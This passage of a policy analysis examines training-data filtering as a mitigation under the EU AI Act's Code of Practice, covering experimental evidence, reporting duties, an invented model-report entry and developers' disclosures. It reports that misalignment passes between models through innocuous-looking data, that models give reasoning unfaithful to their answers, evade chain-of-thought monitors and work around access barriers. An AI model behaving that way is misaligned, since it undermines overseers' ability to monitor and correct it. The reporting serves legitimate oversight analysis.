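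Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor the later filtering experiments measured whether a model's reasoning was faithful. For future work, Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or scheme, and Rathi and Radford suggest removing stories about misaligned AI and information about how people monitor chains of thought. The Code's own example of filtering is therefore plausible, but it has much less experimental support than the removal of biological knowledge.

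### What happened when researchers removed examples of bad behaviour?

The closest evidence comes from models trained on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. According to *Deep Ignorance*, two other teams, led by Maini and by Li, trained such models in 2025, with fewer than 2 billion parameters. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to attack through prompts than models that had seen the harmful text. When the *Deep Ignorance* team attacked Maini's models, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts with many examples of bad behaviour could make them misbehave.

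The team's explanation is that knowledge and propensities depend on training data in different ways. Detailed facts about a virus come from a few documents, which a developer can remove. Insulting people or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special facts, and the model can learn the necessary words from ordinary text. Some exposure to harmful behaviour may even help a model recognise and refuse it. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering appears to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

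Rathi and Radford tested a related worry, that a model without a subject's vocabulary cannot learn to refuse questions about it. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token removal probably worked better because a model can easily tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That ability would not help with toxicity, where the words are familiar.

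Filtering fine-tuning data has also had mixed results. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even if none of the instructions looks harmful. *DataShield* (2026) describes a method for finding the examples most likely to cause this. The researchers took samples of 10,000 examples from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, removed the riskiest 20% and fine-tuned models on the rest. These models answered fewer harmful requests than models fine-tuned on the full samples. But on one test, a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the filtered Dolly data still complied with 60% of harmful requests, compared with 12.75% before fine-tuning.

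Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, show that a trait can also pass from one model to another through data that contains no sign of it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They deleted anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining sequences, and the student became fond of owls too. Misalignment passed to the student in the same way, and traits also passed through computer code and reasoning traces.

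The effect did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on any of the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher. The trait therefore seems to pass from teacher to student through statistical patterns specific to models with the same base, which no keyword list or content classifier would find.

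This is a serious problem for the Code's example, because developers commonly train new models on their own earlier models' output. A developer could remove every visibly unfaithful trace and still pass on the tendency through the traces that remain. It would be safer to record which model produced each trace and exclude all output from models with known problems. This would still be training-data filtering, but by origin instead of content, and the developer would first have to notice the earlier model's problem.

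### Where is filtering "sufficiently robust"?

The case for filtering is strongest for biological knowledge in a hosted model that also has classifiers on its inputs and outputs, because outsiders usually cannot fine-tune the model freely and the classifiers can catch many pasted documents. The evidence for this combination comes from small models and substitute tests, so a signatory should still compare filtered and unfiltered versions of its own models, at least on a smaller scale.

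For open-weight models, the robustness of filtering depends on the attacker. Filtering can probably stop someone who only tries prompts or strips out refusals with a ready-made script, if they have no relevant documents to supply. A group with a suitable dataset can restore much of the lost ability with little compute and then publish the restored model for everyone else. A signatory that relied on filtering alone to reduce an unacceptable biological risk to an acceptable level would therefore be going well beyond the evidence. Relying on filtering is more reasonable when the unfiltered model's risk was already close to acceptable and filtering adds to the safety margin.

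The evidence is weaker for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen and colleagues used a classifier that covered these subjects together with biology, and the combined score does not show how well the filter worked for each. They also did not test fine-tuning. For harmful manipulation and loss of control, the experiments with toxic text and hidden traits suggest that filtering may reduce some unwanted behaviour but is unlikely to be robust on its own under any release strategy.

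Evidence is missing on whether filtering works for cyber offence, which Casper and colleagues list as an open question. A convincing experiment would train matching models with and without exploit code, then test whether the filtered model is worse at finding and exploiting new vulnerabilities, whether it still writes and repairs software well, and how much of any lost offensive ability fine-tuning restores. A signatory that names filtering as a mitigation for this risk would have to supply such results itself.

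## What must signatories report to the AI Office about filtering?

A signatory that filters training data for safety must describe the filter to the AI Office, explain how the filter meets Measure 5.1 and state its limitations. The Code does not expressly require other signatories to explain why they don't filter, but they must still justify their conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable. For an open-weight model, this is difficult without some account of what the model has learned.

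Signatories give the Office most of this information in the Framework and the Model Report. They keep more detailed records, which they provide only if the Office requests them. Article 53 of the AI Act separately requires providers to document how they prepared their data, whether or not they have signed the Code.

| Document | What it contains about filtering | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|---|
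| Framework | The mitigations needed at each risk tier, in general terms | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Model Report | The filter, how it meets Measure 5.1, and its limitations | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Interim report, if the Model Report is late | The reasons for accepting the risk, but no section on mitigations | Without delay, with the full report up to 15 business days late |
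| Updated Framework or Model Report | What changed and why | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Records under Measure 10.1 | A detailed description of the filter, and key decisions | On request |
| Technical documentation under Article 53 | How the provider curated its data, including by filtering | On request |

### Filtering in the Framework

Under Measure 1.1, the Framework contains a high-level description of the mitigations the signatory would need at each risk tier. For filtering, one sentence could be enough, such as "Before training any model that we expect to reach tier 3 for biological risk, we remove documents on enhancing pathogens from the pretraining data." The signatory does not have to specify the type of filter or how much hazardous material the filter should catch.

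The research organisation METR (2025) reads Measure 1.1 as also requiring signatories to describe how they will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. METR relies on a more general sentence in Measure 1.1, under which the Framework describes implemented and planned measures for assessing and mitigating risk. It also relies on the glossary, which counts safety mitigations among these measures. On this reading, a company that plans to filter training data should also describe how it will make the filter robust. METR's interpretation is unofficial but fits the glossary.

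A Framework is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance rules require. The company must confirm it no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy. If the two-week limit is the earlier one, a company planning its first release under the chapter for 1 March 2027 could confirm the Framework as late as 15 February and send it as late as 22 February. The Office would then see the Framework a week before release, long after the company chose its pretraining data. The Framework is more useful for the company's later models, because the Office can learn of a planned filter before training begins.

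The Office can also compare the Framework with the signatory's later practice. At least once a year, a signatory assesses whether it has adhered to its Framework and identifies any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them. This assessment should cover any failure to filter as promised. However, no measure requires the signatory to send the Office this assessment, only the Framework and its updates. The Office would more likely notice the failure from the Model Report, where the promised filter would be missing from the list of mitigations.

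### Filtering in the Model Report

The main reporting duty is in Measure 7.3, point 2, which requires signatories to describe "all safety mitigations implemented", how they fulfil Measure 5.1, and their limitations. The word "all" means that a signatory cannot leave out a filter for being minor. The duty covers only mitigations under Commitment 5, so a signatory does not have to report here that it removed duplicates or spam to improve quality.

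To explain how a filter fulfils Measure 5.1, the signatory must address how well it withstands fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, given the model's release strategy. This explanation may be short for a hosted model, since outsiders cannot retrain it freely. For an open-weight model, the signatory would need to report how much further training it took to restore the missing ability, or state that it did not measure this.

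The drafters give the example that training a model on undesirable behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. A filter for unfaithful reasoning could have a similar weakness, because the unfaithful traces that remain are the ones its detector cannot recognise. The signatory should therefore report whether it tested the model with a different method from the one it used to filter the data.

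Other parts of the Model Report bear on filtering less directly:

- Measure 7.1 covers the model's training method and data in general terms, and how they differ from those of the signatory's other models. A company that filtered hazardous biology for the first time, or stopped doing so, should mention it here.
- Measure 7.2 covers the reasons for proceeding. The signatory gives a "detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.
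- Measure 7.3, point 1, covers the results of the risk analysis, including all relevant model evaluations. The signatory adds at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each of these evaluations, and more if the Office asks.
- Measure 7.3, point 4, covers plans. The signatory describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how future and more advanced models may differ, and which new or materially updated mitigations it intends to implement for them.
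- Measure 7.4 covers outside scrutiny. If independent evaluators tested the filtered model, the signatory includes any available report from them, as far as confidentiality allows.

The provision on plans is valuable because filtering has to start early. It lets a developer tell the Office before the training run, rather than in a report on the finished model, that it intends to filter the data. Under recital (d), information about future developments is subject to change, so a company that drops an announced filter does not breach the Code merely by doing so, unless its Framework also commits it to filter.

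#### Comparing the model with and without the filter

Measure 7.3 also requires a comparison between the model's risks with mitigations in place and its risks when "fully elicited", meaning after testers have done their best to bring out all its capabilities. This works well for an output classifier, because testers can switch it off and measure the difference. They cannot do the same with a data filter, because even a version of the model without refusal training or classifiers would not have been trained on the data the filter removed.

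Testers can get closer to a comparison with an unfiltered model by fine-tuning the filtered model on the removed material, since Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning among the elicitation techniques. This shows how much ability an attacker could restore, but not how dangerous the model would have been without the filter. To find that out, the signatory would need an unfiltered model, which the chapter does not require. The Office can therefore receive a complete Model Report and still be unable to tell how much the filter contributed.

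### Late reports

The signatory gives the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may redact only what national security laws require, so it cannot withhold details of a filter from the Office as trade secrets. The Office must treat the information confidentially under Article 78 of the AI Act.

The chapter does not set a period for the Office to read the report before release, and the signatory does not need the Office's approval. The signatory may also send the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, the signatory provides an interim report without delay, with the information from Measures 7.2 and 7.5, which cover the reasons for proceeding and material changes in the risk landscape. The interim report does not have to include the section on mitigations, which is in Measure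 7.3.

For a model released on 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 22 March. This matters little for a hosted model, because the provider can restrict it if the Office raises concerns. If the provider publishes the weights, people could download them for three weeks before the Office receives the description of the filter and its limitations.

The interim report may still include a good deal about filtering. If the risk is acceptable only because of the filter, the signatory can hardly give a detailed justification without mentioning it. Under Measure 7.5, the report must also contain information the Office needs to understand material changes in the risk landscape. The measure lists information relevant to the effectiveness of mitigations as an example. A discovery that attackers can undo data filters much more easily than experts thought would probably qualify.

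### What a signatory need not report

The chapter does not specifically require any of the following for a filter:

- the keyword list, the classifier or the documents it removed
- the share of the data removed, or the filter's error rates
- filters that the company tested and abandoned
- a comparison with an unfiltered model
- the reason for not filtering, if the company did not filter.

A signatory must give the AI Office a "detailed" justification for accepting the risk, but only "a description" of its mitigations. Under Measure 10.1, the signatory provides a detailed description of the mitigations on request.

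Under recital (c), the level of detail depends on the risk, so a single sentence about a filter is not always enough. Signatories must report all relevant evaluation results, so the Model Report should include the tests of an important filter. A company that relied on filtering to keep biological risk acceptable, but gave no evidence that it worked, would have failed to show how the filter fulfils Measure 5.1.

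### Does the risk justification explain a decision not to filter?

Signatories do not have to explain why they did not filter, but the justification under Measure 7.2 partly makes up for this. How informative the justification is depends on the model.

If a model is far below the signatory's risk tier for biological weapons, the signatory can report the model's test results and say nothing about training data. For a capable hosted model, the justification will probably focus on refusals, classifiers and access controls. The Office can judge whether these safeguards are strong enough, but it may not learn whether the signatory considered filtering.

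A provider that releases an open-weight model without filtering its training data will find it harder to avoid addressing that choice. It has to explain why the risk remains acceptable after users have deleted the classifiers and trained away the refusals. If the model has substantial hazardous knowledge, the provider has few arguments left. It might say that the model is too expensive for most attackers to run, or that it adds little to what they can already find. Either argument would largely explain why the provider saw no need to filter.

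Some developers' safety policies contain marginal-risk clauses, which allow a company to accept more risk if competitors have already released comparably unsafe models. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told the Signatory Taskforce in July 2026 that providers may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict rules on evidence and procedure. The article adds that a provider would have to document which competing model it used for comparison and which checks it still carried out. A signatory therefore could not justify releasing the weights of a model trained on unfiltered data simply by pointing out that another company's open-weight model has the same knowledge. The article also reports that the Office has not yet presented a final method for judging these comparisons.

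Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they have followed the chapter. Rejecting filtering because it would damage the model's medical knowledge is arguably a key decision. Signatories also keep their reasons for choosing any particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method they rely on. A signatory that chose a new form of refusal training over filtering would have to be able to justify the new method, and might do so by comparing the two.

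A company that never considered filtering has no decision about it to record. The Office would learn from the justification whether the risk is acceptable without a filter, but not whether a filter could have reduced it further at little cost.

### Records, updates and incidents

Signatories must keep the detailed description of safety mitigations under Measure 10.1 up to date, and it must remain available for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. For a filter, a useful record would include the classifier's version and threshold, the datasets it screened and the share of documents it removed, though the measure does not list these items.

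The ten-year period clearly covers the detailed descriptions. Whether it covers the key decisions and the justifications for chosen methods is less clear, because these appear in a separate paragraph after the retention rule. The signatory may also compile them when the Office asks instead of keeping them in one place. A careful company would keep them for ten years anyway, because a description of the filter is hard to assess without the reasons for its design.

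#### When the Model Report needs an update

Signatories update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the risk. Several events could have this effect for a filtered model:

- The provider connects the model to a search engine, so it can find the documents that the filter removed.
- Researchers show that a small amount of fine-tuning restores the missing ability.
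- Someone publishes a version of the model with the hazardous knowledge restored.
- The provider fine-tunes the model on new data that it has not filtered.

When a provider deliberately changes a model, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed model. For other updates, it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must give the Office the updated report, with a changelog, within five business days of the update being confirmed.

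Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. No six-monthly update is due if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as use tools) have not changed since the last report, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. An open-weight provider that does not change its model could therefore argue that it owes no six-monthly update, but it would still have to update the report if an outside discovery undermined the filter.

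#### Serious incidents

Under Commitment 9, signatories also report serious incidents separately. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days after the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, depending on the harm. If a model's involvement led to a person's death, the limit is 10 days. The first report covers basic facts such as the harm and the chain of events. A root cause analysis, including "any failures or circumventions" of mitigations, can follow in a later report. If an attacker had restored filtered knowledge before causing the harm, the signatory would have to include what it knew about this in that analysis. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, and signatories keep the documentation for at least five years.

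### What the public sees

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report includes high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the mitigations. The overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes publication as required when needed to reduce risks, which is slightly too narrow because publication may also be necessary to help others assess risks.

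The signatory may remove details that would make its mitigations less effective, and it may protect sensitive commercial information. For filtering, protecting the mitigation would justify withholding the list of removed documents, which an attacker could use to find the same material, and might justify withholding the exact keywords and thresholds. It would hardly justify concealing that a filter exists or which broad subjects it covers. Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason to omit the size and composition of the dataset, but a company could also use it to remove most of what an outside researcher needs to evaluate the filter.

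There is a good case for publishing more about open-weight models, because companies that fine-tune one for medical use need to know that their own training data could restore part of what the developer removed. Publishing this seems to meet the test of necessity, although the measure does not specify who decides whether it does.

### Relief for smaller firms and similar models

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger small mid-caps, may give less detail in their Model Reports as far as their size and capacity require. They still have to describe all their safety mitigations, so a small company could describe its filter briefly but could not leave it out.

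The other form of relief applies to a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning one that presents no materially greater systemic risk than a reference model whose risks the signatory has good grounds to consider acceptable. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the chapter was published or one that has completed the chapter's full assessment. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the signatory must know of no difference, including in safety mitigations, that could materially increase the risk.

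A new model may not qualify for this status if it was trained on unfiltered data and the reference model on filtered data, because the missing filter is a difference in safety mitigations. Adding a filter to an otherwise similar model makes the status easier to justify, provided that nothing else has made the model more dangerous.

With this status, the signatory does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report or commission independent evaluations of the risk in question. If the status holds for every identified risk, the six-monthly updates are not required either. The signatory must still give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model meets the criteria.

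### What the AI Act requires of every provider

The European Commission's *Article 53* (text as consolidated at 27 July 2026) requires providers to keep technical documentation whether or not they sign the Code. The documentation must cover the training process and contain at least the information in Annex XI, and the AI Office and national authorities can request it. The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Openco would have to keep this documentation too.

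According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, Annex XI covers the type and origin of the data, how the provider obtained and selected them, how it curated them (for example, by cleaning and filtering), and its measures for detecting unsuitable sources. Annex XI is binding law, and it is more explicit about filtering than the Code's reporting measures, which never use the word. But it only requires providers to document the curation they did, not to use a safety filter or explain why they have none.

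The Transparency chapter turns these requirements into the *Model Documentation Form*. Signatories may use the form itself or record the same information in another way. Four of its fields are relevant to filtering:

| Field | What the provider describes | Recommended length | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation methodologies | How it processed raw data into training data, including cleaning | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
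| Measures to detect unsuitability of data sources | Any methods for finding unsuitable sources, such as illegal content | Up to 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| How data was obtained and selected | Its methods for collecting, choosing and labelling data | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Decision rationale | How and why it made key design choices in training | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |

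A filter for hazardous biology fits the form's field on data curation because it is part of turning raw data into training data. The form's own example of filtering, however, is the removal of "irrelevant content such as advertisements", which is unrelated to systemic risk. It is less certain that the filter fits the field on unsuitable sources. Unsuitability there depends on the model's intended uses, and a genuine virology paper is not ordinarily an unsuitable source for a general-purpose model.

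The field on decision rationale comes closest to requiring providers to explain why they did or did not filter. However, its recommended 200 words cover all the key training decisions, and the provider chooses which decisions are key. The Office could also infer that there was no safety filter if a complete description of data curation didn't mention one. If the description were only general, the Office could not tell whether the provider had no filter or had left it out.

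The field on data curation is also available to downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model. Annex XII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists curation methods among the information they receive. A company that builds a tool for hospital laboratories could learn that the model has gaps in virology. The Transparency chapter, by Nuria Oliver and Rishi Bommasani, also gives signatories 14 days to answer downstream providers' requests for further necessary information, except in exceptional circumstances.

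The AI Office receives the form only on request. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its tasks. Signatories keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market. A provider such as xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, has not committed to using the form but must still keep the documentation Article 53 requires.

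The separate public summary of training content under Article 53(1)(d) covers the content that a provider used for training, so it gives little information about what a safety filter removed.

### An invented Model Report entry

The following entry shows how an open-weight provider could report a filter. It continues the invented case of Openco and assumes that the company retrained its model on filtered data. The figures are also invented. The scores come from an imaginary test of practical virology, on which Openco's unacceptable tier starts at 60% and its safety margin is 10 points.

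| Entry | Provision |
|---|---|
| "Openco trained this model on 12 trillion tokens of text and code. Unlike our previous model, it did not learn from documents on enhancing viruses." | Measure 7.1, point 1 |
| "A keyword list flagged 6% of pretraining documents. A classifier then reviewed these, and we deleted 1.9% of all documents. We applied the same filter to the fine-tuning data." | Measure 7.3, point 2(a) |
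| "The filter's effect remains after we publish the weights. To test its robustness, we fine-tuned the model on 300 million tokens of virology papers and tried automated jailbreaks." | Measure 7.3, point 2(b), with Measure 5.1 |
| "The model can still use papers that a user supplies. The filter does not cover toxins or chemical weapons. We did not test attackers with access to unpublished data." | Measure 7.3, point 2(c) |
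| "The model scored 31%. It reached 42% when we supplied relevant papers, 45% after fine-tuning, and 49% with both. An earlier version that we trained on unfiltered data scored 68%." | Measure 7.3, points 1(d) and 1(e) |
| "Biological risk is acceptable because the strongest attack we tested stayed below 50%, which is our tier limit minus the safety margin." | Measure 7.2, point 1 |
| "This conclusion would no longer hold if a public dataset restored more of the missing ability than ours did." | Measure 7.2, point 2 |
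| "We intend to extend the filter to toxins for our next model." | Measure 7.3, point 4(c) |

The entry gives more detail than the chapter strictly requires. Signatories must report the test results, because they are relevant to understanding the risk, but the share of documents removed and the score of the unfiltered version are voluntary. Without those two figures, the Office could not tell how much the filter had achieved.

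The weakness in Openco's case is that the combined attack came within one point of the limit, and Openco admits that it did not test attackers with better data. The 10-point margin is supposed to cover this uncertainty, but the entry does not explain why 10 points are enough. Measure 7.2 calls for a detailed justification that includes the safety margin, so Openco would have to add this explanation to complete the entry.

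## What have AI developers disclosed about their filtering?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they filter training data, but their 2026 documents mostly describe filtering for quality, privacy and legality. OpenAI also mentions filtering for "safety" but does not name a hazard or report the filter's results. It was more specific in 2025, when it said it had filtered hazardous biology knowledge out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. These statements are too brief to show that providers accept filtering as the best protection against a systemic risk.

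Companies can describe their filters in the public version of their Framework, in the summary of training content that the AI Act requires, or in a system card, which is a report on a model's abilities and safety that many developers publish at release.

### Filtering for quality, privacy and legality

OpenAI's newest training-content summary, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text data, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI describes the audio and video data in similar terms. It also says that public datasets go through quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering before training.

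Anthropic says less about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The training-data passage of its *System Card* (2026) reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) mentions filtering only for illegal content. The table shows what the two companies state in their summaries and in the training-data passages of their system cards.

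| Purpose of the filter | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Quality filtering and deduplication | Deduplication and "classification", with no stated purpose |
| Personal information | "Advanced data filtering processes" to reduce it | No statement |
| Copyright | Excludes some websites, using a US government list of piracy sites as a signal | No filter, but its crawler follows website owners' instructions "where appropriate" |
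| Illegal content | May use automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking |
| Safety, with no hazard named | Yes, for text, images, audio and video | No statement |
| Hazardous knowledge, such as weapons-related biology | No statement | No statement |

Only the last two rows could concern a systemic risk. "Safety" might equally refer to weapons, hate speech or sexual content. A published paper on how a virus spreads is normally legal, so a filter for illegal content would not remove it. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, so it can find copies of known abuse images but not a new description of a laboratory method. Keyword rules and classifiers could find such a description, but OpenAI mentions them only in connection with illegal content.

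The format of the summary partly explains the gaps. According to the European Commission, the summary should make training data more transparent and help parties such as copyright holders exercise their rights. It has a field for the removal of illegal content but none for hazardous knowledge. A provider could describe a hazard filter in the field for other information about data processing, but OpenAI and Anthropic both marked this field as not applicable. They may still have such a filter, since the field is optional.

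The summaries are more useful on synthetic data, which are relevant to the Code's example of unfaithful reasoning. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra, and says that specialised models may also have generated examples of reasoning. Anthropic discloses that some of its synthetic data came from its own unreleased models. The origin of the data matters because traits can pass from one model to another through data that look harmless. Neither company describes checking whether the reasoning in these data is faithful.

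### OpenAI's framework and its July 2026 account

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the new laws on advanced AI. The document is both the public summary of OpenAI's Framework under the Code and the document required by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

The section on safety mitigations in OpenAI's framework follows Measure 5.1 closely. OpenAI commits to "appropriate" mitigations that take into account the model's release and distribution strategy, and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. It names classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations, but presents them as ways to find out whether it needs further measures. The framework doesn't mention filtering training data. It refers to training data only in the security chapter, which lists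 the data among the assets OpenAI protects from theft.

The chapter on security is much more concrete than the section on safety mitigations. It has a table of measures such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and staff screening, and the safety section has no such list. The Code is also firmer on security than on safety. Harmful manipulation is an exception among OpenAI's safety mitigations, because OpenAI says it believes that measures around the model, such as monitoring after release, may be the best way to address this risk.

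The public summary of OpenAI's Framework does not disclose that the company has filtered training data for safety. This omission is weak evidence about OpenAI's actual practice, because the unredacted Framework that goes to the AI Office may contain more detail.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a broader account of how its practices fit the EU rules. It covers testing before release, system cards, outside testers, the company's two governance frameworks, and labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, but doesn't mention training data or filtering.

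OpenAI's main example of risk management in that account is cybersecurity. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme aims to reduce misuse while giving legitimate defenders access to its models. OpenAI has also worked with European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure since May 2026. In the Code's terms, this is mostly staged access, the fourth example in Measure 5.1. The account is a public-affairs post, not a compliance report, so it covers the mitigations OpenAI chose to emphasise rather than all of them.

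### System cards and the Code's own example

OpenAI's framework refers readers to system cards for details of its risk assessments. The paragraph on training data in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives reducing personal information as the only purpose of the filtering. The safety overview adds that OpenAI's alignment work (making a model behave as its developers intend) extended from "the composition of our pre-training data" to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

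This is the closest OpenAI comes in those passages to describing filtering against unwanted propensities. But a developer can change a dataset's composition by adding good examples as well as by removing bad ones, and OpenAI doesn't specify in the overview which it did.

OpenAI does measure the behaviour of the finished model. In one test, the model met a barrier such as an access error or a content restriction while working on a task. GPT-6 Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, compared with 64% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement reflects all the changes between the two models. The results for this test do not include a comparison with a version of Astra trained on a different data mix, which OpenAI would need to isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

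The results on chains of thought are less encouraging. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, the model could sometimes avoid detection by the company's monitors. OpenAI says it is still investigating, and wants ways of checking models that don't depend on their written reasoning. That part of the overview doesn't mention removing misleading reasoning traces from training data, which is the Code's example of filtering. OpenAI's own framework includes the ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in its second tier for loss of control.

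Anthropic reports that while monitoring the training of Claude Opus 5, it saw cases in which the model gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. This is close to the unfaithfulness that the Code describes. Anthropic calls these cases, together with cases in which the model answered confidently despite being unsure, the most notable observation from its monitoring, but it still rates the overall risk from misalignment as very low. In that passage, Anthropic describes how it detected the problem but doesn't say whether it removed any data as a result.

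### Anthropic's protections against weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It applies this classification as a precaution, because it finds it hard to be certain whether a model has crossed the line. The system card lists the protections that go with it:

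- classifiers that check use of the model in real time
- controls on who can get an exemption from those classifiers
- rewards for people who report flaws, and intelligence on threats
- rapid responses to new jailbreaks
- security against theft of the model's weights.

Data filtering is not on this list. Anthropic had tested it a year earlier, in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but they present their result as research and do not claim that released Claude models were trained on data filtered this way. The "classification" that Anthropic mentions for Opus 5 may have developed from that filter or be unrelated to it. If Anthropic did filter weapons-related material, it still was not confident enough to treat the model as below the threshold.

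The general wording also recurs from model to model. Anthropic's Transparency Hub entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 again refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods". Even if this wording is accurate for every model, readers cannot tell from it whether a filter changed between two of them.

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and it thinks any cyber skill the model shows probably comes from general improvements. When Anthropic turned off its safeguards and asked the model to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model wrote a complete working exploit in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Claude Opus 4.8. This result does not test a cyber filter, because leaving out special exercises is a much weaker measure than removing all text about security. But it does suggest that a filter limited to offensive exercises would achieve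 little, because the model acquired much of the ability without them.

Anthropic addresses the remaining risk by monitoring the model's internal activity with software and using a second model to decide whether to block a conversation. Security professionals can apply for an exemption.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for legal compliance, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the Code and the Californian law. In a post on the Californian law, Anthropic says the framework includes risk tiers, mitigations, protection of model weights and responses to incidents. Anthropic doesn't list training data separately, though filtering could come under mitigations.

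### Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI

The documents from OpenAI and Anthropic don't show whether the other five large signatories, including Google and Mistral AI, filter for systemic risks.

Some developers have published frameworks that could include a commitment to filter. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares Measure 5.1 of the Code with company policies, including Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025, both published after the final Code. Even a clear commitment in a framework would only show what a company planned. Showing that the company filtered its data would require a statement about a particular model that identifies the hazard and the stage of training.

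### An open-weight signatory model and a non-signatory

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss model card that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had developed for GPT-4o, a hosted model.

The sentence identifies the hazard that the filter targets, the stage at which it was applied and where it came from. It does not give the share of data that OpenAI removed, the filter's error rate or its effect on the model's knowledge. The disclosure is also relevant to hosted models, because OpenAI first built the filter for GPT-4o, so it can't have been a response to the special risks of open weights.

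EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that has not signed the Code, developed the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper gives the size of the keyword list, the share of documents removed at each stage, test scores with and without the filter, and the attacks that defeated it. Readers can judge from these details how much the filter achieved, which they cannot do from OpenAI's sentence about gpt-oss.

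The difference is partly because EleutherAI was publishing an experiment, not launching a product. Its models are also far too small for the safety chapter to apply. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and co-wrote the paper, told Fortune that AI companies avoid revealing details of their pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. Both concerns would remain even with an excellent filter, because an exact description of what it removed would also reveal what the company had collected.

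Meta is a more typical non-signatory because it is a commercial developer that may have models with systemic risk. It refused to sign the Code but still published a safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework, which the Future of Life Institute includes in its comparison. The version compared, 1.1, is dated 14 July 2025, four days after the Commission published the Code. Meta would have to describe a filter for a specific model before its practice could be compared with OpenAI's statement about gpt-oss.

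### What has changed since the mapping of July 2025

The main earlier baseline is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared the third draft of the Code with safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures in the safety and security section.

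This shows that the draft was largely in line with what leading companies already said they did, but not that five companies filtered for systemic risks. Filtering was one of seven examples within a single measure in the third draft, so a company's description of its output classifiers could have counted as a relevant passage for that measure. Stelling and colleagues also state that their study does not indicate legal compliance.

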